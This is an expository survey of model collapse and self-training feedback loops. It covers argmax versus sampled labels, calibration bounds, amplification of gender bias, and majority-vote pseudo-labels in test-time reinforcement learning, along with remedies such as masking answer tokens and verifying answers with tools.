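The retraining methods above improve one classifier on data that its developers control. Across model generations, developers have less control over the data. People post images and text labelled by the current model, and developers collect these along with human-labelled material to train the next model. Taori and Hashimoto illustrate the risk with photographs of female healthcare workers. Two-thirds of the women are nurses and one-third are doctors, but nothing in the pictures shows which is which, so every image has the same two-thirds posterior probability of "nurse".

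An argmax labeller labels every image "nurse", so after one round, a model trained only on the new labels has no examples of doctors to learn from. The argmax labels are more accurate, with 67% correct compared with 56% of sampled labels, but sampled labels keep the share of nurses at two-thirds on average. If people label half of the new images and the argmax labeller labels the other half, five-sixths of the new labels are "nurse". Repeating this moves the share of "nurse" labels in the whole pool towards five-sixths but no further, because people keep adding labels.

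### Systematic shift and random drift

In a finite set of images, the share of nurses among sampled labels is slightly above or below two-thirds. The next model learns that slightly wrong share, and its own labels vary around it, with no tendency to return to two-thirds.

*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) analyses the simplest form of this process. Each generation estimates the share of doctors from n sampled labels, then samples n labels for the next. If the current share is p, the next number of doctors follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability p. The expected share is still p, but a model trained on no doctor labels can never produce one, and likewise for nurses. Every chain therefore ends at 0% or 100% doctors. Doctors disappear with probability two-thirds, which is the starting share of nurses, and nurses disappear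 with probability one-third, so the average over many chains is still one-third doctors.

The table compares this drift with the shift from argmax labels. The typical drift is the standard deviation across chains, which after t rounds is √(p(1 − p)[1 − (1 − 1/n)ᵗ]), where p is the starting share.

| Labels per generation | Typical drift in the doctors' share, 1 round of sampling | Typical drift, 100 rounds of sampling | Shift, 1 round of argmax labels |
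|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7 points | 38 points | 33 points |
| 10,000 | 0.47 points | 4.7 points | 33 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 points | 0.47 points | 33 points |

More data slows the drift caused by random sampling but does not reduce the shift caused by argmax assignment. Suresh and colleagues prove that a class with λ examples in the original data survives k rounds with a probability of at least 1 − exp(−λ/k). With 1,000 doctors at the start, the chance that some remain after 500 rounds is at least 86%. When a normal distribution is repeatedly refitted to its own samples, its standard deviation shrinks towards zero over roughly n rounds, where n is the sample size. In the balanced example from the classical calculations, argmax assignment cut the variance from 1 to 0.64 in one step, regardless of sample size.

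Much of the research on model collapse, the loss of rare content and variety in models trained on the output of earlier models, is based on random drift. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) compares it to genetic drift in the Wright–Fisher model, where one variant of a gene eventually takes over a finite population by chance alone. *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (2025) gives a more general proof, in which the average over chains of models stays at the original distribution while individual chains become noisier and, without fresh outside data, collapse.

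A developer can distinguish random drift from the effect of argmax labelling by running the loop several times. Random drift makes a minority class grow in some runs and shrink in others, whereas argmax labelling of overlapping classes shrinks it in nearly all of them.

### Consistent calibration

Taori and Hashimoto set a limit on the systematic part. Each round of their procedure adds m human-labelled examples and k model-labelled examples to a pool, then trains a new model on the whole pool. A bias statistic φ assigns a number to each labelled example. If φ is 1 for the label "nurse" and 0 for any other label, its average is the share of examples labelled "nurse".

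They call a training procedure consistently calibrated, with error δ, if the average of φ over the model's predictions is expected to differ from its average over the training data by at most δ. This has to hold for every possible labelling of the same population of images, because the labels in the pool change from round to round. They then prove that after any number of rounds, the expected bias of the model's predictions differs from that of the human labels by at most

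(m + k)/m × δ.

A worst case shows where the factor comes from. Let p be the share of nurses in the human labels, and suppose that every model overstates the share in its training data by exactly δ. When the pool settles at a share q, the new data must have that share too:

q = [m p + k(q + δ)] / (m + k), which gives q = p + (k/m)δ.

The model's predictions add another δ, so they exceed the human share by δ(m + k)/m, where m and k are the numbers of new labels from people and from models. This excess is 2δ if people supply half of the new labels and 5δ if they supply a fifth. With no human labels, there is no limit.

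The proof assumes that δ does not grow as the dataset grows. When an argmax labeller is given indistinguishable images, δ can be as large as one half, because a bare majority in the training data becomes 100% of the predictions. The bound then allows any outcome, even if humans provide half of the new labels. For a model that learns the share of each label exactly and samples its labels, δ is zero.

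Both the definition and the bound concern averages over training runs, so they don't limit random drift. A set of chains in which doctors vanish two-thirds of the time and nurses vanish the rest of the time would count as unbiased. Human labels also limit this drift. If each generation trains on 1,000 new labels and 200 of them are human, the share of doctors keeps fluctuating around one-third, typically by about 2.5 percentage points.

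### Three feedback experiments from 2022

Taori and Hashimoto tested the theory on two image tasks and one text task. The first image task used small CIFAR-style photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, with dogs making up 50% of the data. The first model trained on 50,000 human-labelled images, and each round added 5,000 more images. After 90 rounds, the share of images that the model labelled as dogs had risen by 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Accuracy improved by 1.6% and 2.4% respectively, because the dataset had grown tenfold. The bias grew more when they kept the training set at its original size, which suggests that the extra data had been reducing the calibration error.

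The second experiment used imSitu, a collection of photographs labelled with an activity and the people and objects involved. In activities where 60% to 80% of the people were labelled female, the overall figure was 70% in the data, but the first model already predicted 90%. After 16 rounds, the predictions reached 97% when the model labelled 80% of the new images, and 95% when it labelled half. With a δ of 20 points, the bound is over 100% in both cases, so it sets no limit on the bias. For activities with a male majority, the share of female predictions fell below 10%. The predictions moved towards whichever label was already more common, as expected with argmax labelling. However, when the model labelled 80% of the new images, feedback added only 7 of the 27 extra points, and the other 20 were already present in the first model's predictions.

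The third experiment used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fine-tuned to complete sentences from the web. The model wrote 80% of the new completions in each round. One version used nucleus sampling, which draws each word at random after excluding the least likely ones. The other used beam search, which looks for the most probable completion and is therefore close to argmax. The number of quotation marks served as a simple measure of repetitive text. After 13 rounds, the average per completion had risen from 0.4 to 0.6 with nucleus sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search, which exceeded the theoretical bound.

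Toxic completions were already the minority, and beam search made them rarer, so amplifying the imbalance reduced harmful output in this case. A separate classifier rated 23% of the human completions as toxic, compared with 14.5% of those from the first models. By the end, the figure was still 14.5% with nucleus sampling but had fallen to 11.5% with beam search.

### How an argmax classifier can act like a sampler

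The dog experiment used argmax predictions, yet the share of dogs hardly changed. One reason is that the classes barely overlap, so the classifier can identify about 94% of such images correctly. The other is a property of networks that fit their training data exactly. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) discovered this property in several kinds of classifier in *Distributional Generalization*.

In their main example, Nakkiran and Bansal train a network until it reproduces every label in a training set where 30% of the dogs are labelled "cat". The network then labels about 30% of new dogs "cat", although the best rule would ignore the wrong labels because most dogs are still labelled "dog". The network's predictions for other animals are unaffected. They call this distributional generalisation, meaning that the predictions on new data have roughly the same distribution as the training labels, including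 their errors.

A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training image, illustrates how this can happen. Photographs of nurses and doctors differ in lighting, pose and background, even if none of these reveals the profession. For about two-thirds of new photographs, the most similar training image is labelled "nurse". The prediction for any one photograph is fixed, but over many photographs the irrelevant details make the predictions resemble random draws from the training labels. A network that has fitted every label exactly seems to behave similarly. One that smooths over individual labels, because of a penalty or a short training run, is more likely to predict the majority class every time.

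This property protects the class shares but lowers accuracy as much as sampled labels do. It also preserves random label errors, which retraining averaged out in the experiments by Das and colleagues.

Distributional generalisation is a conjecture with experimental support, not a theorem. It applies to groups of inputs that the network can learn to tell apart, such as dogs and other animals. A classifier can fall well short of it, as the imSitu model did when its first predictions were 90% female after training on data that was 70% female. Language models usually see their training text too few times to fit it exactly, so Taori and Hashimoto deliberately overfitted GPT-2 by training it five times as long, and again generated text with beam search. The final number of quotation marks fell from 5.7 to 0.8, close to the 0.6 of nucleus sampling. But the model became much worse at predicting unseen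 text, and 25% of its five-word phrases appeared in the training data, compared with 11% before. Overfitting this much explains the effect, but it is hardly a practical remedy.

### Labels between sampled and argmax

Many labellers fall between sampling and argmax. Developers often set a temperature T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a temperature near 0 gives argmax labels. The table shows the share of nurses if each model learns only from the previous model's labels, with unlimited data.

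| Temperature | Nurses after 1 round | Nurses after 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 68% | 76% |
| 0.7 | 73% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 100% |

The effect of even a mild temperature, such as T = 0.9, compounds over the rounds because each round multiplies the log-odds by 1/T. This shift is systematic, so a larger sample would not reduce it.

In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang (2026) relabeled 5,000 CIFAR-10 images over 25 generations. Only the labels came from the model. The first network learned from true labels, the second from an equal mixture of true labels and pseudo-labels, and the rest from pseudo-labels alone. Zhang used a temperature of 0.1 for the relabeling, which turns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.98 and 0.02. Accuracy peaked early and then declined. The predictions became more confident before the decline was visible, and in many runs the model later became badly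 calibrated and stopped giving some classes any substantial probability.

A network that reproduced its own labels perfectly would have stopped changing, as in the logistic regression example. The continuing decline probably came from small errors in each fit, which the sharpening turned into confident labels. The experiment was a stress test, with few images and no human labels after the second generation.

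Zhang also trained GPT-2 on whole texts written by the previous generation. The entropy of the model's predictions fell steadily from 3.48 to 0.78 over ten generations. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better, improved from 30.9 to 23.0 by the second generation and then rose to 208 by the tenth. A developer who checked only perplexity would have seen progress at first. When 10% of the training text was human-written, the final perplexity was 29.7.

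### Why self-training sharpens a language model

Training on a model's own samples does not have to make it more confident. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, explain why with a short calculation. Let p(y) be the probability that a model gives to an answer y. Training on y moves the parameters in the direction that raises log p(y) fastest, which is the gradient of p(y) divided by p(y). If the model samples its answers exactly, y occurs with probability p(y), so the average direction is

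sum of p(y) × [gradient of p(y)] / p(y) = gradient of [sum of p(y)] = 0.

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Individual samples still push the model in random directions, but these pushes average to zero in expectation.

They then ran a loop in which the conditions did not quite hold. Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, answered 3,000 trivia questions in each of five rounds and trained twice on every answer. It sampled short whole answers at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.95, which keeps only the most probable words, up to a total probability of 95%. If one word has a probability of 95% or more, it is always chosen, as it would be with argmax. This happened for 73% of the words in the first round and 90% after five rounds.

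Accuracy on a separate set of 600 multiple-choice questions barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%. Confidence was corrected to match accuracy at the start but ended 4.9 percentage points too high. Accuracy on the highest-confidence fifth of answers fell from 86.7% to 80.0%. The entropy of the generated answers fell by 60% over four rounds.

| Training loop | Entropy kept per round |
|---|---|
| Top-p sampling, each answer used twice | 80% |
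| Exact sampling, each answer used twice | 86% |
| Top-p sampling, each answer used once | 94% |
| Exact sampling, each answer used once | 100% |

Repetition was therefore the larger cause. Each question has a single sampled answer, and training on it twice pulls the model towards that answer instead of the full range of answers it might have given. The last row comes from only one run, but it agrees with the calculation. In that run, the entropy of the generated answers stayed stable, but confidence on the multiple-choice questions ended 7.3 points too low.

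Top-p sampling is also a mild form of argmax labelling for ordinary classes. In the 80/20 example with a separation of 2, one round would reduce the smaller class from 20% to 19.3%, whereas argmax labels would reduce it to 16%. The loss comes from members of the smaller class that lie deep inside the larger one, where the smaller class has a posterior probability below 5%.

Sumit and colleagues also tested a confidence filter. Training on the more confident half of the answers left the model 4.6 points overconfident, while training on a random half left it calibrated. This was a single run, but the direction of the effect matches the earlier calculation for confidence thresholds.

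### Random draws that repeat

Sampling preserves the shares only if the random draws are independent. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) found that one line of code can make the draws dependent. Programs generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed. In vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, setting one seed for a batch gives every text in it the same sequence of random draws.

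Suppose a sampler labels a photograph by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and choosing "nurse" if the number is below the posterior probability of "nurse". Making a separate draw for each photograph gives sampled labels. If all the photographs share one draw, every photograph whose posterior probability of "nurse" is above that number is labelled "nurse", and the rest are labelled "doctor". A shared draw of 0.5 therefore gives the same labels as argmax. Before the draw, each label still has the right chance of being "nurse", so no test on a single photograph would reveal that the draw was shared.

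Liu and Han had StableLM-2, a 1.6-billion-parameter model, write 2,100 training texts in each generation, each a whole continuation of an encyclopedia passage. They sampled at a temperature of 1 with top-p at 0.95 and measured the fraction of four-word sequences that were unique. When all the texts shared one seed and later generations reused it, this fraction fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations. It was 0.955 with a new shared seed in each generation and stayed at 0.999 with a separate seed for each text. Reusing the seed makes chance errors accumulate in the same direction, because the words sampled in one generation become more probable and the same random draws then favour them again.

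With separate seeds, five of the eight models Liu and Han tested changed only slowly, as the theory of random drift predicts. The other three still became incoherent within three generations, which random draws can't explain. Liu and Han also examined data released with a 2025 study of model collapse. In one iteration, three-quarters of the texts appeared between 54 and 60 times each, which is consistent with a shared seed in batches of 64. The software may therefore partly explain reports of very fast collapse, although Liu and Han didn't establish how much of that study's results the duplication explains.

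### Gender bias in regenerated biographies

Whole texts can carry associations that no one has labelled. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 equally represented professions. The model then generated biographies, sampled at a temperature of 0.9, for the next round of training. In the "continued" version, it continued from the opening of a human-written biography and wrote about half of each text. In the "prompted" version, it wrote a complete biography after seeing three human-written examples.

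In the bias test, each model chose between a person's true profession and a related one, such as nurse and physician. The equal-opportunity gap is the difference between men and women in how often the model chooses correctly. The table gives the root-mean-square of this gap over all professions, in percentage points. The starting value, after one round of training on human biographies, was 13.2. In the first two rows, each round continued training the previous round's model, while in the next two, each round restarted from the same model. The last row is a control that kept training on the human biographies.

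| Training texts | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued, training further | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Prompted, training further | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Continued, restarting | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Prompted, restarting | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |
| Human only | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – |

Bias grew in every version at first, but it kept growing steadily from round to round in fewer of them. Much of the increase came in the first round of generated text. In the second row, the gap later fell almost to its starting value, while accuracy fell from 80% to 72%. The smaller gap does not necessarily mean the model became fairer, since a model that gets worse at recognising a profession may perform equally poorly for men and women.

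The gender gap changed consistently for some professions. In the first version, the model correctly identified female nurses 9 percentage points more often than male nurses at the start and 43 points more often after five rounds. For other professions, the changes looked more like noise. Among people working as fashion or other models, the gap favoured women by 21 points in round 4 and men by 24 points in round 5.

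Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness deteriorates before general ability, but their control complicates this. On a broad test of knowledge, the first version fell from 42.1% to 33.8% after four rounds of training on generated text. The control, a model with the same amount of training on human biographies, scored 34.6%. Most of the loss would therefore have happened without generated text, but the increase in the gender gap would not.

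The cause of the increase is less clear than in the nurse example. No step assigned argmax labels, but sampling at a temperature of 0.9 favours common wording, and the model's first fit to the biographies had already widened the gap from 10.3 to 13.2. All the training runs used the same temperature, so comparing them can't separate the effect of temperature from that of model fitting.

### Does bias settle at an equilibrium?

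Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025) report a different result in *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*. They gave Gemma-2-2b-it, a small chatbot model, 50 short instructions, such as a request to describe a nurse's duties. These instructions had low, medium or high levels of gender bias. The model wrote five new instructions from each one, then five from each of those, for three generations. Its outputs were whole texts, sampled at a temperature of 0.7.

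One of the two main measures of bias used embeddings, which represent meaning as lists of numbers, to count instructions that were much closer to stereotypically male or female examples. The other used rules to count how often gendered instructions paired a pronoun with the stereotypical occupation.

| Starting bias | Embedding measure, start and end | Rule-based measure, start and end |
|---|---|---|
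| Low | 0.080, 0.109 | 0.200, 0.342 |
| Medium | 0.180, 0.134 | 0.467, 0.579 |
| High | 0.273, 0.203 | 0.542, 0.535 |

By the embedding measure, bias rose where it started low and fell where it started higher, which they interpret as movement towards an equilibrium of 0.11 to 0.13. The evidence for a common level is weak. The third chain was still at 0.203 after the last generation, and the first chain's starting value of 0.080 corresponds to only four of 50 instructions. By the rule-based measure, bias rose in two chains and hardly changed in the other.

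More importantly, they never retrained the model. Repeatedly passing text through one fixed model tends to move the text towards what that model usually writes, wherever the text started. When each generation trains a new model, that usual output can change as well. A training loop can still have an equilibrium, as in the nurse example with half human labels, but that equilibrium depends on the supply of human data.

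### When a trait grows and when it fades

The broadest test of retraining on whole texts found little systematic growth in the models' traits. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, including flattery, superstitious optimism and hostility to humanity. Each model then generated text to train the next, and training restarted from the original model each time. The study used another language model to score the trait's strength from 1 to 100, and counted an increase of at least 15 points in the fourth round or later as amplification.

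Only 12 of 270 trials with generated documents amplified the trait. In the others, it stayed about the same or faded. Amplification in chat responses was also rare and sensitive to small changes. Superstitious optimism grew when the model was given 24 examples to establish it and 30 or 40 responses per round, but with 26 examples it almost disappeared by the sixth round. A mystical tone stayed roughly constant with 250 or 1,000 responses per round. This pattern resembles random drift, which is large in small samples and has no preferred direction. In the few cases of strong growth, the text usually deteriorated too, and one model ended up producing mostly lucky emojis.

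Direct preference optimisation, a different training method, did produce reliable growth. It trains a model on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. Roe and colleagues always labelled the latest model's response as preferred over the original model's, and kept training the same model from round to round. Superstitious optimism and the mystical tone increased over successive rounds, in some runs to an extreme. When they restarted each round from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared.

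Here, every comparison rewards the model for moving further from the original rather than for imitating its own distribution. The updates therefore add up instead of cancelling, and the zero-gradient calculation does not apply. Rewarding a model for matching its own majority answer can also push it in a consistent direction, even though each answer is a random sample.

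## Language models trained towards their own majority answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced a way to reward a language model for matching its own majority answer, without any human labels. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, trains a model on the questions of the test itself, without the answers:

1. The model writes 64 solutions to a question, sampling each one at random.
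2. A program extracts the final answers and takes the most common one as the pseudo-label.
3. Of the 64 solutions, 32 go into training. Each gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. An update makes solutions with an above-average reward more probable and the others less probable.
5. The updated model answers the question again in a later round, and a new vote replaces the old label.

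Zuo and colleagues made 10 training passes over the 500 problems of the mathematics test MATH-500, and 80 over AIME 2024, a smaller and harder set from an American school competition.

### The vote as an argmax label

The most common of many sampled answers is usually the model's most probable answer, so majority voting estimates the argmax label. If that answer has probability p, the average reward for matching it is also p, and training increases p. This reduces −log p, the min-entropy that argmax self-training minimises. Training also alternates between labelling and refitting, as classification EM does, except that each refit is a small step instead of a complete one.

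Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, calculates the size of the step for a question with two possible answers and three votes. On average, an update changes the log-odds of an answer in proportion to

p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

This is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below, so the more likely answer becomes even more likely, whether or not it is right. With one sample instead of three, every answer would be its own majority answer, and the average change would be zero.

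In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove that a model ends up always giving its initial majority answer, provided that the majority never changes and its probability rises in every round. The proof needs a slightly stronger condition, because a probability can keep rising and still level off below 1. Their experiments mostly agree with this result. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small language model, on 25 problems, one at a time, with a related reward for confident solutions. In 22 cases, the model's most probable answer stayed right or stayed wrong. In the other three, it changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

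The resemblance to CML is limited because the "classes" here are the possible answers to one question, and training doesn't fit a distribution of questions for each answer. A mathematics problem also has only one correct answer, so majority voting by a labeller with the correct posterior would always pick it. Of the five premises of the classical result, argmax labels, mutual refitting and the absence of anchor labels hold here, but overlapping classes and a model of the features do not. The harm must therefore come from the model's own errors, which repeated voting can amplify.

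### What more votes can correct

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability 0.4 and gives one particular wrong answer with probability 0.6. A majority of 9 samples is wrong 73% of the time, and a majority of 65 is wrong 95% of the time. If the probabilities are swapped, these majorities are wrong 27% and 5% of the time. The last column of the table combines the two kinds of question.

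| Samples in the vote | Wrong labels, right answer at 60% | Wrong labels, right answer at 40% | Wrong labels overall, if the wrong answer leads on 30% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 46% |
| 9 | 27% | 73% | 41% |
| 65 | 5% | 95% | 32% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 100% | 30% |

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, give the general formula for two possible answers. Let B be 1 if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let V be the chance that a finite vote picks the less probable answer. The chance of a wrong label is then

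B + (1 − 2B)V.

V falls exponentially with the number of votes, but B does not change. The 30% floor in the table is the average of B over the questions. More votes from a fixed model cannot remove it, just as more data cannot remove part of the CML error. Without outside information, the model's developers generally can't tell which questions make up the 30%, because a wrong answer with 95% of the votes looks the same as a right answer with 95%.

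### How accuracy rises despite wrong votes

In the original experiments, training on votes helped far more often than it hurt. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, its score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

The AIME result is surprising because only 37% of the initial pseudo-labels were right. Zuo and colleagues point out that 92% of the individual rewards were nevertheless correct. The model's answers were so scattered that the most common one made up only 16.6% of the total. When the pseudo-label is wrong, every other wrong answer still correctly gets a reward of zero. All the rewards are correct on the 37% of questions with a correct pseudo-label, and about 83% are correct on the rest, which gives roughly 90% overall, close to the reported figure.

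That figure is less reassuring than it seems, because every rewarded solution to a question with a wrong label is wrong. *TRUER* (2026) audited the rewards while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained on MATH-500. Late in training, overall reward accuracy stayed high, but 82% of the reward errors were rewards for wrong answers.

Before training, a majority vote among 64 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 66.4% of MATH-500. After training, single answers were right on 83.4%. Making the model favour its initial majority answer on each question could not have raised accuracy above that of the first vote, so what the model learned from one question must have helped with others. Some of what it learned probably concerned the format and length of answers. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did worse on the easiest level of MATH-500 (25.9%) than on the middle level (36.3%), which suggests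 that difficulty was not the main obstacle. Training cut its solutions to the easiest problems from about 2,340 tokens to 620.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers a more general explanation. Each update adds up the gradients from many questions, all acting on the same parameters. A question's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. If the errors from wrong votes point in unrelated directions, their sum grows only with the square root of the number of questions, while the signal shared by the correct gradients grows in proportion to the number of questions. Going from one question to 256 would then multiply the errors by about 16 and the shared signal by 256.

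A comparison on five models found no detectable difference between the average direction of majority-vote updates and that of updates with true labels. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer, but the combined update still pushed the model towards the right answer on 82% of them. Flipping 30% of the true rewards at random left the update's direction intact, but flipping the same share by a rule based on solution length destroyed it. Increasing the batch size cannot fully remove the effect of errors that push the update in the same direction.

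The comparison does not rule out harm that builds up slowly. For the main model's first batch, the 95% interval for the cosine between the two directions goes down to 0.965, so there could be a perpendicular component about a quarter as large as the useful one. The analysis also leaves out questions where all 16 sampled solutions were wrong. True labels give no signal on these questions, but majority voting still reinforces a wrong answer. In full training runs, the model trained on true labels ended with higher majority accuracy on new questions than the model trained on its own majority answers.

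He et al. tested an extreme case by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 32 problems for which its majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 updates, none of the pseudo-labels matched the true answers, yet accuracy had improved on two separate tests, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. The model had learned the wrong answers to those 32 problems without becoming worse at mathematics in general. The result did not hold for larger training sets.

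### When every answer becomes "1"

He and colleagues trained a model for 600 updates on problem sets of different sizes. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, the reward kept rising while true accuracy collapsed. When they tuned the settings for stability and trained for longer, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 updates.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded such a collapse in *Don't Peek at the Answer*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 7,500 mathematics problems, using the majority answer among eight of the model's own solutions as the label for each problem. Accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, while the average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996. The maximum reward was apparently 2, with one point for matching the majority and one for a readable format. By the end, the model answered almost every problem with "1", which is the correct answer to about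 2.4% of them.

A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, deteriorated more slowly. Its score on a validation set rose from 76.3% to 79.8% and then fell to 75.1%. Stopping at the peak would have kept the gain, but finding the peak requires trusted labels because the decline can't be detected from the reward.

Ye and colleagues explain the collapse with a simplified model of the last step, in which the score of answer k is

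wₖ · h(x) + bₖ.

Here h(x) summarises the question and the reasoning so far, and bₖ is a preference for answer k that is the same for every question. This preference has the same role as log πᵢ, the log class proportion in CML's criterion C₂. It also reinforces itself, as the estimated proportions did in the 80/20 mixture, because each vote that "1" wins raises the preference for "1" on every other question. Once all the solutions agree, they earn the same reward, so none is above average and training stops changing the model. The proof shows that models already near this collapsed state move towards it, but not that every run must reach it.

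The initial imbalance is in how often the model gives each answer, and it can exist even when the true answers are balanced. Suppose A is the right answer to half of the questions and B to the other half. The content of each question shifts the model's log-odds by 1 towards the right answer, and a general preference shifts them by 0.5 towards A. The model then gives the right answer with probability 82% on the A questions and 62% on the B questions, so the right answer is the more likely one on every question.

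If training changes only the general preference, Ding's formula gives an average push of 0.095 towards A from the A questions and 0.058 towards B from the B questions. The preference for A therefore grows until A also leads on the B questions, and accuracy ends at 50%. If the content of each question shifted the log-odds by 2 instead, the push from the B questions would be larger and the preference would fade. As in the mixture, the feedback amplifies the preference when the evidence separates the classes too weakly.

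Ding uses the same mechanism to explain why large training sets collapse. Each parameter that affects a single question learns only when that question comes up, while a shared preference learns from all of them. With more questions, each one stays undecided for longer, which gives the shared preference more time to grow. In Ding's simulations, collapse begins at about

N = 2.6 / (λ² ln(0.096/F)) questions,

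where F is the value of p(1 − p)(2p − 1) at the start and λ is the strength of the shared influence. If λ is 0.1 and the leading answers start at 60%, the limit is about 370 questions. If they start at 75%, it is about 10,000, and above 79% a small shared preference always fades in this model. CML's error merely failed to shrink with more data, whereas here a larger training set can cause the failure.

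Ding also trained a small neural network in which the shared direction could be removed. Removing it prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought the collapse back. But the theory predicted whether individual runs would collapse no more accurately than a rule that always predicted collapse.

### Keeping the reward away from the answer

Ye and colleagues' remedy, OM-GRPO, still rewards solutions for agreeing with the others, but it applies updates only to the formatting and the reasoning before the answer, not to the answer tokens. Training therefore doesn't directly change the preference bₖ, and the model can increase its reward only by writing reasoning that leads to the popular answer.

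Averaged over nine benchmarks, OM-GRPO raised Qwen3-1.7B-Base from 24.0% to 35.2%, almost as high as training on true answers (35.6%). Majority voting reached 32.6%, but only because Ye and colleagues used labelled data to choose its best point before the collapse. When they removed the mask, the collapse returned. Letting a quarter of the reward's usual effect reach the answer was safe, but half caused a gradual decline and three-quarters a rapid collapse. These tests are better evidence that masking prevents collapse than the paper's proof is, because the model could in principle still learn reasoning that always ends in "1". Only a penalty on changing the reasoning discourages that, though it didn't happen in ten passes through the data.

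OM-GRPO also replaces the all-or-nothing reward with a soft one, the share of solutions that give the same answer. With two possible answers and many samples, the average push is p(1 − p)(2p − 1), the same as for a majority vote among three samples. Unlike a soft label, this reward therefore still favours the more common answer.

The third component adds votes that take little compute. The model reads pairs of its own solutions and gives a short final answer for each pair. If one of the two solutions was right, the model chose the right answer about 90% of the time after early training. Comparing solutions adds information that sampling more of them doesn't. When Ye and colleagues left out the comparisons and sampled 64 solutions instead of 8, the average score stayed at 34.4% and each update took five times as long.

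Rewarding variety across the whole batch is a more direct way to stop the drift towards one answer. In Ding's network, a large enough bonus stopped the model from favouring a single answer everywhere, but the instability then moved to another pattern that the questions shared, and accuracy still suffered.

### Using the same votes differently

The damage also depends on how training uses the votes. In *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models*, Kulkarni (2025) studied a classification task at Flipkart, an online retailer. A model with 3 billion parameters classified product photographs by attributes such as colour or pattern, choosing from fixed lists. It answered seven times for each attribute, and training used only cases where more than half of the answers agreed.

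Fine-tuning on the majority answers as if they were true labels cut accuracy from 75.1% to 66.5%. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of a majority and a minority answer from the same kind of vote, raised accuracy to 85.7%. Ordinary fine-tuning with 1,000 unlabelled product listings had improved accuracy to 78.5%, so the harm came with the larger dataset. Kulkarni suggests that the model became fixed on its early mistakes. The preference method skips unanimous cases, which have no minority answer to form a pair, and this may have limited the feedback. These results come from one dataset, however, and preference training did amplify traits in the experiments by Roe and colleagues.

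Several methods adjust the vote or the size of the update without outside evidence. Wang and colleagues make more cautious updates on questions with split votes, and their method matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons. Cautious updates reduce the harm from unlucky samples but can't correct a wrong answer that clearly leads. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks the leading answer's share of the vote and how often the pseudo-label changes. These signals can reveal that a right answer is losing its lead, but a wrong answer that has led from the start looks as stable as a right one.

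*CoRE* (2026) compares the solutions' reasoning as well as their answers. A smaller group of solutions can be chosen over a larger one if its solutions agree with one another closely enough. Majority voting is the special case that ignores the reasoning. Comparing the reasoning should help when wrong solutions reach the same answer through different reasoning, but not when they all make the same mistake.

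### Checking answers with tools

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) corrects the pseudo-label before training by using tools such as a calculator or a logic solver, whose results don't depend on how popular an answer is. A language model turns each solution into a short program, runs it and compares the output with the solution's answer. If they match, the solution counts as several votes, five in the setting that worked best.

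Suppose 30 solutions give the same wrong answer and 15 give the right one, and 2 of the wrong solutions and 8 of the right ones pass the check. If each solution that passes counts as five votes, the wrong answer gets 28 + 2 × 5 = 38 votes and the right one gets 7 + 8 × 5 = 47. The right answer therefore receives the reward, and the update no longer strengthens the model's mistake.

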